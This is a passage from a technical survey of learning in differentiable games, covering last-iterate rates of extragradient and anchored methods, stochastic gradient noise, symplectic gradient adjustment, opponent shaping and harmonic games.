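With constraints, ‖v‖ is no longer a valid error measure. If a player minimises the loss x over 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the solution is x = 0, but the gradient there is 1. The *tangent residual* removes the part of the gradient that pushes against the boundary, so it is zero at this solution. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, 2022) uses it to prove a 1/√T last-iterate rate for both methods on any convex set. The key step for EG is showing that the tangent residual never increases from one iterate to the next.

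### Why the average does better

EG's last iterate converges slowly because the method repeats the same step. Golowich and colleagues proved a lower bound for all methods that repeat one fixed update, using essentially the game σxy in many dimensions. If each update multiplies the error by a polynomial in J of degree k (k = 2 for EG), then for some σ, ‖v‖² is still at least L²R²/(20Tk²) after T steps. They also showed that decreasing EG's step size over time does not improve the order of its rate.

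Averaging gets around this because the errors of players who circle an equilibrium point in different directions and largely cancel. For a game with linear v, we can see this from the EG update itself, ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηv(uₜ), where uₜ is the trial point. Adding up T updates gives

η(v(u₀) + … + v(u_{T−1})) = ω₀ − ω_T.

Since v is linear, the average of these gradients is the gradient at the average trial point ū, so

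v(ū) = (ω₀ − ω_T)/(ηT).

EG never increases the distance to the solution, so the right-hand side has norm at most 2R/(ηT). The squared norm of v falls as 1/T² at the average trial point, compared with 1/T at the last iterate. For example, with σ = 0.02, η = 0.5 and R = 1, the players are still 0.61 from the equilibrium after 10,000 steps. At that point ‖v‖ is about 0.012, while at the average trial point it is about 0.0001.

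When the losses are curved, the gradient at an average generally differs from the average of the gradients. Jensen's inequality still gives a rate of 1/T for the gap, but the general guarantee for ‖v‖² weakens to 1/T. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026) point out in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* that averaging can also destroy a solution's expected sparsity or low rank.

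### How anchoring recovers the loss

Anchoring gives the last iterate the benefit of averaging. The idea comes from a fixed-point method that Benjamin Halpern published in 1967. Let S(ω) be the point that some method reaches from ω in one step. The anchored version mixes that point with the starting point:

ωₜ₊₁ = ω₀/(t + 2) + ((t + 1)/(t + 2)) S(ωₜ).

The first iterate is then the mean of ω₀ and S(ω₀). If v is linear, the second is the mean of ω₀, S(ω₀) and S(S(ω₀)), and so on. In a bilinear game, the last iterate of the anchored method is therefore the average of the unanchored method's iterates.

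Yoon and Ryu applied a similar pull to both halves of the EG step:

u = ωₜ + βₜ(ω₀ − ωₜ) − αₜv(ωₜ),

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + βₜ(ω₀ − ωₜ) − αₜv(u), with βₜ = 1/(t + 2).

They proved that its last iterate achieves the 1/t² rate for ‖v‖² in every convex-concave problem with Lipschitz gradients, not only in linear ones. If αₜ starts at 0.618/L and decreases towards about 0.437/L according to a set formula, then

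‖v(ωₜ)‖² ≤ 27L²R²/((t + 1)(t + 2)).

A constant step of 1/(8L) also works, but the constant rises from 27 to 260.

The proof tracks the quantity

Vₜ = ½αₜ(t + 1)(t + 2)‖v(ωₜ)‖² + (t + 1) v(ωₜ)·(ωₜ − ω₀),

which never increases. By monotonicity, v(ωₜ)·(ωₜ − ω*) is at least zero, so the second term can't fall below −(t + 1)R‖v(ωₜ)‖. The first term grows as t²‖v‖² and the second can offset only an amount of order tR‖v‖. For Vₜ to stay below its initial value, ‖v‖ must shrink at least as fast as 1/t.

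EG's lower bound does not apply here because βₜ changes at every step. To reduce ‖v‖ to 0.001LR, EG with any fixed step size needs at least about 368,000 steps on the worst bilinear game, by the formula at the start of this section. Anchored EG needs at most about 5,200 steps on any convex-concave game. Yoon and Ryu also proved that no first-order method can guarantee this reduction with fewer than 1,000 gradients, even if it updates x and y separately. Anchored EG computes two gradients per step, so it needs at most about ten times this minimum.

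### Anchored gradient descent-ascent and a proof found by AI

Is extragradient necessary, or is the pull enough by itself? Ernest Ryu, Kun Yuan and Wotao Yin had already studied GDA with anchoring in 2019:

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − αₜv(ωₜ) + βₜ(ω₀ − ωₜ).

The method needs only one gradient per step. When αₜ is proportional to 1/(t + 1)ᵖ, ‖v‖² provably falls as 1/t^(2−2p) for any p strictly between ½ and 1. The exponent approaches 1 as p approaches ½, but the proof excludes p = ½ itself. Nobody knew whether the method could achieve the 1/t rate or whether, for example, an extra logarithmic factor was unavoidable.

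In April 2026, Surina and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that it does achieve 1/t, with the schedules

αₜ = 1/(L√(t + c)) and βₜ = c/(t + c), for any c ≥ 2.

With these schedules, a plain gradient step can multiply the squared distance to the equilibrium by up to 1 + αₜ²L² = 1 + 1/(t + c). The pull has strength c/(t + c), so it weakens at the same rate and is always strong enough to contain this growth.

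The first step of the proof shows that the players stay within a bounded region. Expanding the update and using monotonicity gives

‖ωₜ₊₁ − ω*‖² ≤ (1 − βₜ + 1.5αₜ²L²)‖ωₜ − ω*‖² + (βₜ + 2βₜ²)R².

With the schedules above, the squared distance never exceeds 12R², by induction, so the players stay within (√12 + 1)R, or about 4.46R, of where they started.

Next, the proof shows that the moves become shorter. Let dₜ = ωₜ₊₁ − ωₜ. Subtracting two consecutive updates and using monotonicity again gives, from t = 1 on,

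‖dₜ₊₁‖ ≤ (1 − 1.15/(t + 1 + c))‖dₜ‖ + 4.46cR/(t + c)².

The last term comes from the changing schedules. Because the coefficient 1.15 is greater than 1, the shrinking outweighs this term, and ‖dₜ‖ is at most E/(t + c) for some constant E. If the coefficient were 1, this argument would add a logarithmic factor to the bound.

Finally, rearranging the update turns these two bounds into a bound on v:

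v(ωₜ) = (−dₜ + βₜ(ω₀ − ωₜ))/αₜ.

Both terms in the numerator are of order 1/t. Dividing by αₜ multiplies them by L√(t + c), so ‖v‖ falls as 1/√t and ‖v‖² as 1/t.

An AI system at Google DeepMind found this proof on its own and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The researchers translated it into ordinary mathematics for the paper with the help of another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ryu and colleagues had earlier analyzed the method by approximating it with a differential equation, whereas the AI's proof works directly with the discrete steps.

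Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, extended the theorem within the same month to games with constraints or certain non-smooth penalties. After each step, the method projects the players back onto the permitted set. The main trick is to record the push from the constraint as a vector and add it to the gradient. The update then looks like the unconstrained one, and the same three steps work. They used the same schedules and obtained

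tangent residual ≤ 25(√12 + 1)cLR/√(T − 1 + c).

For c = 2, the bound is about 223LR/√T. Without constraints, ‖v‖ is at most LR at the starting point, and the bound falls below LR only after about 50,000 steps. So the theorem establishes the order of the rate, but its constants are too large to predict how long a typical run will take.

### Anchoring with optimism, and its disadvantages

A method can achieve the faster 1/t² rate with one new gradient per step if it also remembers the previous one. Sohrabi and colleagues combined OG with anchoring:

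uₜ = ωₜ + βₜ(ω₀ − ωₜ) − η(1 − βₜ)v(uₜ₋₁),

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + βₜ(ω₀ − ωₜ) − ηv(uₜ), with βₜ = 2/(t + 6).

For step sizes close to the upper limit of 1/(2√3L), the bound on ‖v(ωₜ)‖² is about 264L²R²/(t + 6)². The earlier anchored Popov method has a bound of the same order, but its analysis needed a changing step size, whereas this method has only η to tune. With exact gradients, storing one old gradient improves the rate much more than moving from p > ½ to p = ½ does in anchored GDA.

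Sohrabi and colleagues also give a simple explanation of why anchoring helps. The pull is equivalent to adding (βₜ/αₜ)(ω − ω₀) to v, which makes the game strongly monotone with constant βₜ/αₜ. This resembles weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, except that the anchoring pull is towards the starting point and disappears over time, because a constant pull would leave the players short of the equilibrium.

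The anchor's pull can slow the players down on an easy game. In the game xy, the pull and the gradient step of anchored GDA eventually balance, leaving ‖v‖ at about c/√t for players who start at distance 1. With c = 2, ‖v‖ is still about 0.02 after 10,000 steps, whereas EG with η = 0.5 halves ‖v‖ about every seven steps. Gorbunov and colleagues make this point in defence of OG, which converges sublinearly in monotone games and linearly in strongly monotone ones under the same step-size rule. The optimal methods have to be tuned to the kind of game, so the user must know which kind it is.

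Anchored EG has two other disadvantages. First, it is hard to use in online learning, where a player wants a guarantee that holds whatever its opponents do and sees only the gradient at the point it plays. OG provides such a guarantee with suitable step sizes, but neither EG nor anchored EG does. Second, outside monotone games, the pull toward the anchor can make the method converge to an undesirable stationary point. One example is a linear network with three weights in sequence, whose loss has a flat stationary point where all the weights are zero. Anchored EG converges to that point if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps, while EG and OG escape it from almost every starting point.

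### When the Lipschitz constant is unknown

All these step sizes depend on L, which is often hard to estimate, and a cautiously high estimate makes the steps needlessly short. L may also not exist. For instance, the derivative of x⁴ gets steeper without limit as x grows, so no single L works for every x.

Shen and Kılınç-Karzan developed a version of EG that adjusts its step size using observed gradients and requires neither L nor the size of the domain. A second version, for games in which v is only locally Lipschitz, shortens a trial step if it fails a test and can lengthen the step again later. Only finitely many trial steps fail over the whole run. Both versions handle constraints, and the tangent residual of the last iterate is o(1/√T), meaning the residual times √T goes to zero.

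The o(1/√T) result is consistent with the 1/√T lower bound for EG because it fixes one game and then lets T grow, whereas the lower bound picks a new game for each T, with σ proportional to 1/√T. For σxy with a fixed σ, EG eventually converges linearly, but this becomes visible later when σ is smaller. We therefore can't determine from an o(1/√T) rate alone how many steps a given accuracy will take. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan tested their methods on matrix games and three other kinds of problem, and report significant improvements over existing methods, especially where v is only locally Lipschitz.

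### Turning an average into a last iterate

For one class of games, players can get the averaged rate at the last iterate without designing a new method. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, let each player run an ordinary learning algorithm privately and actually play the running average of its suggestions. If the private suggestions are x₁, x₂, …, the player's move at time t is

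x̄ₜ = (x₁ + … + xₜ)/t.

The difficulty is that the private algorithm needs the gradient its suggestion would have received, and the player sees only the gradient ḡₜ at the averages. If each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy and in the opponents' joint strategy, ḡₜ is the average of the gradients at the private suggestions. The player can therefore recover the missing one:

gₜ = tḡₜ − (t − 1)ḡₜ₋₁.

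Passing gₜ to the private algorithm makes it behave exactly as it would have if everyone had played the private suggestions. The last iterate of the actual game is then the average of the private iterates. The players do not have to communicate, and the guarantee holds at every step. If it only had to hold at a step fixed in advance, the problem would be trivial, since the players could run any algorithm and switch to its average in the final round.

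Cai and colleagues applied this reduction to optimistic multiplicative weights, an algorithm that gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its past payoffs and counts the latest payoff twice. The algorithm's own last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly, but after the reduction, two players with d₁ and d₂ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1 have a gap of at most 2(log d₁ + log d₂)/T after T steps. The gap falls below 0.01 within about 2,800 steps when each player has 1,000 actions, and within about 5,500 when each has a million. Earlier last-iterate bounds of order 1/T grew polynomially with the number of actions. If the players see only the payoff of the action they took, the rate drops to about T^(−1/5).

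The reduction works for matrix games and for networks of matrix games between pairs of players. Cai and colleagues note that it does not extend to general convex-concave problems, because the formula for gₜ fails when the losses are curved, whereas EG, OG and the anchored methods still converge on these problems.

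## What does gradient noise do to the rates?

The rates so far assume exact gradients. In practice, each step uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, whose gradient equals v(ω) only on average. The usual model replaces v(ω) with v(ω) + ζ, where the noise ζ has mean zero and, under the bounded-variance assumption, an expected squared length of at most σ².

### Noise in a rotating field

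In minimisation, the pull towards the solution counteracts most of the noise. On the loss (x² + y²)/2, a gradient step of size η multiplies the expected squared distance to the minimum by (1 − η)², and the noise adds at most η²σ². The pull is of order η and the noise of order η², so a smaller step weakens the noise more than the pull. The two balance at a squared distance of ησ²/(2 − η).

On f = xy, the inward pull of EG is only of order η², the same as the noise. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, add noise of variance σ² to one player's gradient and obtain

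E‖ωₜ₊₁‖² = (1 − η² + η⁴) E‖ωₜ‖² + η²(1 + η²)σ².

The two effects now balance at σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²), which is above σ² for every step size below 1.

| Step size | Remaining squared distance, gradient descent on (x² + y²)/2 | Remaining squared distance, EG on xy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33σ² | 1.67σ² |
| 0.1 | 0.053σ² | 1.02σ² |
| 0.01 | 0.005σ² | 1.0002σ² |

With a constant step size, both methods converge only to a neighbourhood of the solution. For gradient descent, shorter steps can make that neighbourhood arbitrarily small, and steps that shrink at a suitable rate give convergence to the minimum. On xy, no step-size schedule makes EG converge to the solution, because the recursion implies that the expected squared distance never falls below σ² or its starting value, whichever is smaller.

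The averaged iterate does better, as it does without noise. When the domain and the noise variance are bounded, its duality gap falls as 1/√T. Hsieh and colleagues note that no method can improve on this rate without further assumptions.

### How stochastic EG diverges

Bounded variance is often unrealistic on an unbounded domain. In a bilinear game with matrix A, if a minibatch gives a random estimate Â of A, the error in the first player's gradient is (Â − A)y, which grows with y. *Solving Stochastic Variational Inequalities without the Bounded Variance Assumption* (Alacaoglu and Kim, 2026) therefore allows a variance of up to σ² + B²‖ω − ω₀‖², where ω₀ is the starting point. Replacing ω₀ with a solution changes only the constants.

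Under this kind of noise, EG can move away from the solution for good. Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*, show this with a dataset of n examples, in which example i affects only the pair (xᵢ, yᵢ). Without the small curvature term in their version, the game is

f(x, y) = (1/n)(x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ).

The noise vanishes at the equilibrium, so σ is zero, and EG with exact gradients converges linearly. Now let the players draw one minibatch for the trial step and another, independently, for the update, and add up the gradients within each batch. There are three possibilities for each pair:

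- If the pair is in both batches, it takes an EG step, which multiplies its squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴.
- If it is only in the update batch, it takes a plain gradient step, which multiplies its squared distance by 1 + η².
- If it is not in the update batch, it stays where it is.

When each batch contains a fraction p of the data, the expected squared distance changes by a factor of

1 + pη²(1 − 2p + pη²)

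per step. If p is at most one half, this is above 1 for every step size. With p = ½ and η = 0.5, the expected squared distance grows by 1.6% per step, whereas with the full dataset it shrinks by 19%.

Growth in the expected squared distance doesn't prove that a typical run diverges, since a few extreme runs can dominate the mean. *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Yoon and Loizou, 2026) gives an example where the expected squared distance increases at every step but the players still converge with probability one. But in the game above, typical runs do diverge. At p = ½, a pair takes EG steps and plain steps equally often, and the product of the two factors is 1 + η⁶, which is above 1.

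### One sample or two?

Using the same minibatch for the trial step and the update would fix the problem in this example, because each pair would then either take a full EG step or not move. It would also avoid drawing a second minibatch. But Yoon and Loizou prove that neither version is better in general.

Their examples have two equally likely samples whose average is a pure rotation in the plane. If we treat the players' position as a complex number, each sample's gradient multiplies it by some λ. The same-sample version multiplies the position by 1 − ηλ + η²λ², and the independent-sample version by 1 − ηλ + η²λλ′, where λ′ is the trial sample's multiplier. For small η, the logarithm of the distance to the solution changes on average as follows.

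| λ for the two samples | Same sample, change per step | Independent samples, change per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + i and −2 + i | +1.5η² | −2.5η² |
| 3i and −i | −2.5η² | +1.5η² |

In the first row, one sample pulls the players inwards and the other pushes them outwards. When the sample is reused, the average of λ² is 3, so the term meant to correct the rotation pushes the players outwards. With independent samples, the average of λλ′ is i² = −1, as it would be without noise. In the second row, the samples differ only in the speed and direction of rotation. Reusing the sample gives the right correction for each rotation, while an independent trial sample often corrects for the wrong one. The game of Chavdarova and colleagues has this second kind of noise.

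With steps proportional to 1/√t, the version with a plus sign diverges with probability one, and the average of its trial points is unbounded. Steps that shrink faster prevent this. For steps proportional to 1/tʳ with r between ½ and 1, Yoon and Loizou prove for both versions that the gap at the average trial point falls as 1/t^(1−r) with high probability, where the gap counts only deviations within a bounded region. They also show that no unconditional guarantee is possible in general, because an unlucky series of early samples can carry the players arbitrarily far away.

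For this, the same-sample version needs the gradient of every sample to be Lipschitz, not just the average v. In a counterexample with one variable x between 0 and 2, one sample has gradient 2x for x < 1 and −1 for x ≥ 1, and the other has gradient 0 for x < 1 and 3 for x ≥ 1. The average is min(x, 1), which is monotone and Lipschitz, and the solution is x = 0. From a point above 1, only the second sample can push x down. If its trial step crosses 1, the gradient there is zero and x doesn't move. If the trial step doesn't cross 1, an update of the same length or shorter doesn't either. So when the trial step is at least as long as the update, x never gets below 1, even though the variance is bounded.

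### Longer trial steps, shorter updates

The simplest remedy keeps the independent samples and gives the trial step and the update different sizes, α and η. On xy, the recursion becomes

E‖ωₜ₊₁‖² = (1 − 2αη + η²(1 + α²)) E‖ωₜ‖² + η²(1 + α²)σ².

The pull is now of order αη and the noise of order η². Reducing η with α fixed therefore shrinks the noise faster than the pull, as in minimisation. With α = 0.5 and η = 0.01, the remaining squared distance is about 0.013σ², roughly eighty times less than when both step sizes are 0.01.

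The steps have to shrink for the method to reach the solution itself. Hsieh and colleagues prove convergence with probability one in every unconstrained monotone game with a Lipschitz v, provided αₜ stays below a fixed limit, the sum of αₜηₜ is infinite, and the sums of ηₜ² and αₜ²ηₜ are finite. Equal trial and update steps can't meet these conditions, because the sum of ηₜ² would have to be both infinite and finite. In a simulation on xy, EG kept cycling when both steps were 1/t^0.6, but converged to the solution with trial steps of 1/t^0.1 and update steps of 1/t^0.9.

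A rate requires more, namely that ‖v(ω)‖ is at least γ times the distance to the nearest solution. With constant steps, the squared distance then falls linearly until it is of order

(σ²/γ²)(αL + η/α).

Both α and η/α must therefore be small for an accurate result. With shrinking steps, the expected squared distance falls as 1/t^(1/3). If v is linear, the term αL disappears, the trial step can stay constant, and the rate improves to 1/t. The nonlinear case is slower because the average of v over noisy trial points differs from its value at their mean, which biases the update.

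When the gradient noise vanishes at the solution, methods with constant step sizes can converge linearly all the way to it. In the game of Chavdarova and colleagues with p = ½, a trial step size of 0.5 and an update step size of 0.2 reduce the expected squared distance to the solution by 2.75% per iteration.

This remedy can fail if the players reuse the trial sample. In the first row of the table above, the average of λ² is positive, so a longer trial step strengthens the outward push. Yoon and Loizou prove that the same-sample version can diverge with probability one even when the steps meet all of Hsieh and colleagues' conditions.

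### Larger batches and variance reduction

One can also reduce the noise itself. Averaging b independent samples divides σ² by b, so EG on xy ends up at a squared distance of about σ²/b. A fixed batch size still leaves a neighbourhood, and convergence to the solution requires growing batches. Alacaoglu and Kim use batches proportional to k log k at step k. Their method, a close relative of EG, brings the expected ‖v‖ below ε in about 1/ε² steps. Since the batches also grow to about 1/ε², it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradients in total, apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds for a randomly chosen iterate and allows the variance to grow with distance. (Chavdarova, Pagliardini and colleagues (2020), in *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax*, instead dampen noise and rotation by regularly moving the players part of the way back to an earlier position.)

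Variance reduction gets a more accurate gradient out of a small batch. The method of Chavdarova and colleagues, SVRE, occasionally stores a snapshot ω_S of the parameters and computes the full gradient v(ω_S). At later steps it draws an example i and uses

vᵢ(ω) − vᵢ(ω_S) + v(ω_S)

as its estimate of v(ω). The estimate is correct on average. Its noise comes only from the difference between the first two terms, so it vanishes as the players and the snapshot approach the solution. EG with these estimates converges linearly to the solution in strongly monotone games. Its cost is of order n + ℓ/μ example gradients for each constant-factor reduction of the error, where ℓ is a smoothness constant between L and L²/μ. SVRE was also the only method they tested that converged on their bilinear example.

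Each SVRE step needs two example gradients for the trial point and two for the update. SVRE also takes a new snapshot about once every n steps, which adds roughly one more example gradient per step. The total is about five per step, compared with two for ordinary stochastic EG. The full gradient requires a finite dataset, while a GAN's generator can draw unlimited random inputs.

### The last iterate without strong monotonicity

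Several 2026 papers improved the last-iterate guarantees for general monotone games. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, Zheng, Li and So (2026) add (τ/2)(‖x‖² − ‖y‖²) to f, which makes the game strongly monotone with constant τ, and then run stochastic EG or OG as usual.

The new term provides a pull, but it also moves the solution. At the new solution v equals −τω, so ‖v‖ is of order τ. After T steps, the noise leaves the players at a distance of order σ/(τ√T) from the new solution. A larger τ increases ‖v‖ at the new solution but reduces this distance, and with τ proportional to T^(−1/4) both are of order T^(−1/4). If T isn't known in advance, τ has to shrink during the run, and the rate for the gap slows to t^(−1/5), although EG without constraints keeps the rate t^(−1/4) for ‖v‖.

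Anchoring avoids the loss. Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, run anchored GDA with one noisy gradient per step. The anchor's pull is still proportional to 1/t, but the step size ηₜ shrinks as t^(−3/4) instead of the t^(−1/2) used without noise. The pull takes about t steps to erase an error, and in that time the noise adds about tηₜ²σ² to the squared distance from the path the same steps would follow without noise. This amount would not shrink with step sizes of t^(−1/2), but with t^(−3/4) it falls as t^(−1/2), so the distance falls as t^(−1/4). The shorter steps also slow the convergence of the noiseless path to t^(−1/4).

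In the table, the restricted gap counts only deviations within a bounded region. The residual is the length of a projected gradient step divided by its step size. If there are no constraints, the residual equals ‖v‖.

| Method | Last-iterate rate | Error measure | Bound on the variance | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored OG, Sohrabi and colleagues | t^(−1/4) | ‖v‖, without constraints | σ² + c²‖v‖² | One |
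| Regularised EG or OG, Zheng and colleagues, T known | T^(−1/4) | Restricted gap | σ² | Two for EG, one for OG |
| The same, T unknown | t^(−1/5) | Restricted gap | σ² | Two for EG, one for OG |
| Anchored GDA, Kim and Alacaoglu | t^(−1/4) | Residual or restricted gap | σ² + B²‖ω − ω₀‖² | One |
| The same with variance reduction | t^(−1/2) | Residual | σ² + B²‖ω − ω₀‖² | Two |

Letting the variance grow with distance doesn't worsen the rate's exponent, but it requires shorter steps, so Kim and Alacaoglu replace L by √(L² + 2B²) in the step size. The growing variance also makes the restricted gap less informative, since noise may move the players out of any region chosen in advance. Kim and Alacaoglu therefore prove their main results for the residual.

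At a rate of t^(−1/4), each further digit of accuracy takes 10,000 times as many gradients, compared with 100 times at t^(−1/2). The variance-reduced version reaches the faster rate by keeping a running estimate of v and correcting it at each step. The correction requires evaluating the same sample at two points, so the method doesn't suit players who see only the noisy result of the move they made. Methods with nested loops also need on the order of 1/ε² gradients to reach a residual of ε, but under weaker assumptions. A lower bound shows that this order is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. Sohrabi and colleagues consider the most important open problem in the stochastic theory to be closing the gap between 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε² without variance reduction or growing batches.

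## Do the rates carry over to many players and partly shared interests?

The proofs for EG, OG and the anchored methods assume that v is monotone and Lipschitz, but they don't depend on the number of players. Under these assumptions, the same rates hold with the same constants for any number of players. For example, v is monotone if every pair of players has its own convex-concave game and each player's loss is the sum of its losses in those games, because v is then a sum of monotone fields, one for each pair. Results that depend on the min-max form, such as the slingshot step sizes, don't extend in this way.

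Knowing only that a game is zero-sum does not help when there are more than two players. As Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, any game becomes zero-sum if we add one more player whose loss is minus the sum of the other players' losses.

### How shared interests break monotonicity

The earlier game with losses x²/2 + 3xy and y²/2 + 3xy is the case a = b = 3 of the family with losses x²/2 + axy and y²/2 + bxy. In every game in this family, each player's loss is strongly convex in that player's own variable, and the origin is a Nash equilibrium. The rows of J are (1, a) and (b, 1), so its eigenvalues are 1 ± √(ab). The game is monotone only if |a + b| ≤ 2.

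| a | b | Eigenvalues of J | Monotone? | Plain gradient method, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 1 ± 10i | Yes | Spirals in |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 and 0.1 | Yes | Converges |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.63 and 0.37 | No | Converges |
| 2 | 2 | 3 and −1 | No | Moves away |

With a = b = 2, each gradient step multiplies a displacement in the direction (1, −1) by 1 + η, and an EG step multiplies it by 1 + η + η², so extrapolation makes the players leave the equilibrium faster. On the line y = −x both losses equal −1.5x², so both players gain without limit by moving away together. The point they leave is still a Nash equilibrium, because the definition requires only that neither player can gain by moving alone.

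The game with a = 4 and b = 0.1 converges even though it isn't monotone. The local rates depend only on the eigenvalues of J, so they also hold for any number of players and any mixture of interests. Without monotonicity, however, the players generally aren't guaranteed to get close enough for a local rate to apply.

### The potential part and the Hamiltonian part

Balduzzi and colleagues split the Jacobian of any game into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

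J = S + A, with S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2.

In the example, the off-diagonal entries of S are (a + b)/2 and those of A are ±(a − b)/2. S contains the players' own curvatures and the shared part of their interests in the coupling, while A contains the opposed part. Since u·Au is zero for every vector u, a game is monotone exactly when S has no negative eigenvalue at any point, so the opposed part can slow convergence but can't make a game non-monotone.

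If A is zero everywhere, v is the gradient of a single function φ, and the game is a *potential game*. The players then descend φ together, so the theory of ordinary minimisation applies. With a = b, the potential is (x² + y²)/2 + axy, which has a saddle at the origin when a = 2.

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game *Hamiltonian* if S is zero everywhere. In continuous time, the players of such a game conserve H = ½‖v‖², because ∇H = Aᵀv is perpendicular to v. Gradient descent on H instead leads to a stationary point, provided J is invertible and H grows without limit far from the origin.

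Some games are both Hamiltonian and zero-sum, but neither class contains the other. The losses x(y − 1) and −(x − 2)y give a Hamiltonian game that isn't zero-sum. The zero-sum game with losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²) is a potential game, with φ = x² − y², and isn't Hamiltonian.

### Symplectic gradient adjustment

Balduzzi and colleagues replaced the Jᵀv term of consensus optimisation, which can attract players to a maximum, with Aᵀv:

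ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − η(v + βAᵀv).

This method is called symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA). In a potential game, Aᵀv is zero and SGA reduces to gradient descent. In a Hamiltonian game, Aᵀv is the gradient of H. Computing the adjustment requires the products Jv and Jᵀv, which together take about as much work as two extra gradients.

On the game with a = 10 and b = −10, the plain gradient method is stable only at step sizes η below about 0.02. Balduzzi and colleagues found that it converged extremely slowly at η = 0.01 and diverged at η = 0.032, while SGA converged at both. SGA tolerates larger steps because its adjustment changes the eigenvalues. With β = 0.1, for example, they go from 1 ± 10i to 11 ± 9i, which raises the step-size limit to 0.109. If each method uses its best step size, SGA then needs 16 steps to reduce the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of 1,000, and the plain method needs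 1,389.

The sign of β matters because a positive β can make SGA converge to a point where each player is at a maximum of its own loss. Suppose the losses are −εx²/2 − xy and −εy²/2 + xy. The origin is such a point, and it weakly repels the players while they rotate around it, but SGA with small steps converges to it if β is greater than ε. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore use two inner products to choose the sign at each step. The sign of v·∇H, which equals v·Sv, suggests whether the nearby stationary point is stable, and the sign of Aᵀv·∇H shows whether the adjustment points towards it.

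SGA is designed to find a *stable fixed point*, where v is zero, J is invertible and S has no negative eigenvalue. When both players have the loss xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium but not a stable fixed point, because it is a saddle of their common loss. Conversely, a stable fixed point may not be a local Nash equilibrium. With losses x³ + xy and −xy, the origin is a stable fixed point, but the first player could lower its loss by reducing x slightly.

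Letcher and colleagues proved that SGA converges to a stable fixed point when started nearby, if its parameters are small enough, and that it avoids strict saddles, where J has an eigenvalue with negative real part. An intermediate result gives a bound on β. If S has no negative eigenvalue and J is invertible, the adjusted direction makes an acute angle with ∇H whenever 0 < β < 4/(σ_max − σ_min), where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S, so small steps reduce ‖v‖.

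Unlike the results for EG, these theorems give no convergence rate in terms of L, μ and γ. The closest result bounds a single step. For a convex function with an L-Lipschitz gradient, a move at angle θ to the gradient can lower the function by at least cos²θ‖∇f‖²/(2L). Turning this into a rate would require a lower bound on cos θ along the whole path. SGA may also raise a player's own loss to improve stability, which its designers accept because they care about where the system settles. This is reasonable for a GAN but less suitable for self-interested players.

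### Opponent shaping

Another group of methods has each player anticipate how the others will learn. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the first player minimises

ℓ₁(x, y − α∇_yℓ₂(x, y)),

its loss after the opponent's predicted next step. It also takes into account that changing x will change that step, so it can steer the opponent. The later *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) assumes full access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients, which is a lot to ask of separate players.

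LOLA can miss the equilibrium altogether. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, describe two riders on a tandem who face in opposite directions, with losses (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. The stationary points form the line x + y = 1, where the two losses add up to zero. Each LOLA player pushes harder because it expects the other to give way. If they settle, they do so where

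x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

For α = 0.1 this is 4/3, and the average loss is 4/9 instead of zero.

Removing the steering term gives a method called LookAhead, which treats the opponent's predicted step as fixed. Its direction is (I − αJₒ)v, where Jₒ contains the off-diagonal blocks of J, so it is zero wherever v is zero. Letcher and colleagues proved that LookAhead converges locally to stable fixed points in every differentiable game for small enough α. They also introduced stable opponent shaping (SOS), which restores the steering term with a weight p between 0 and 1. SOS limits p so that the players never move against the LookAhead direction, and makes p shrink as ‖v‖² near a stationary point. These restrictions give SOS the same local guarantee.

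The proof shows that all eigenvalues of the update lie inside the unit circle, so the method converges locally at a rate that is at least linear. But it doesn't give the convergence factor, a usable bound on α, or the size of the region where the rate holds.

Steering can still be useful because, when interests are partly shared, some equilibria are better than others, and converging quickly to a bad one is of little use. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each remembers the last round. Players trained with SOS or LOLA mostly learned tit-for-tat, with an average loss near 1, while those trained with LookAhead, SGA, consensus optimisation or plain gradient descent mostly learned to defect, which has a loss of 2.

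### Linear rates in harmonic games

*Harmonic games* can have many players and need not be monotone, but a linear rate is now known for them. Each player chooses probabilities over a finite list of actions. The game is harmonic if we can attach positive weights to the players' actions so that, at every combination of actions, the weighted changes in loss from all one-player deviations sum to zero. In matching pennies, for example, the winning player would raise their own loss by 2 by switching, and the losing player would lower theirs by 2, so equal weights satisfy the definition.

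An equivalent condition is that there are positive player weights mᵢ and a point ω*, with every action's probability above zero, such that

m₁v₁(ω)·(ω₁ − ω₁*) + … + mₙvₙ(ω)·(ωₙ − ωₙ*) = 0

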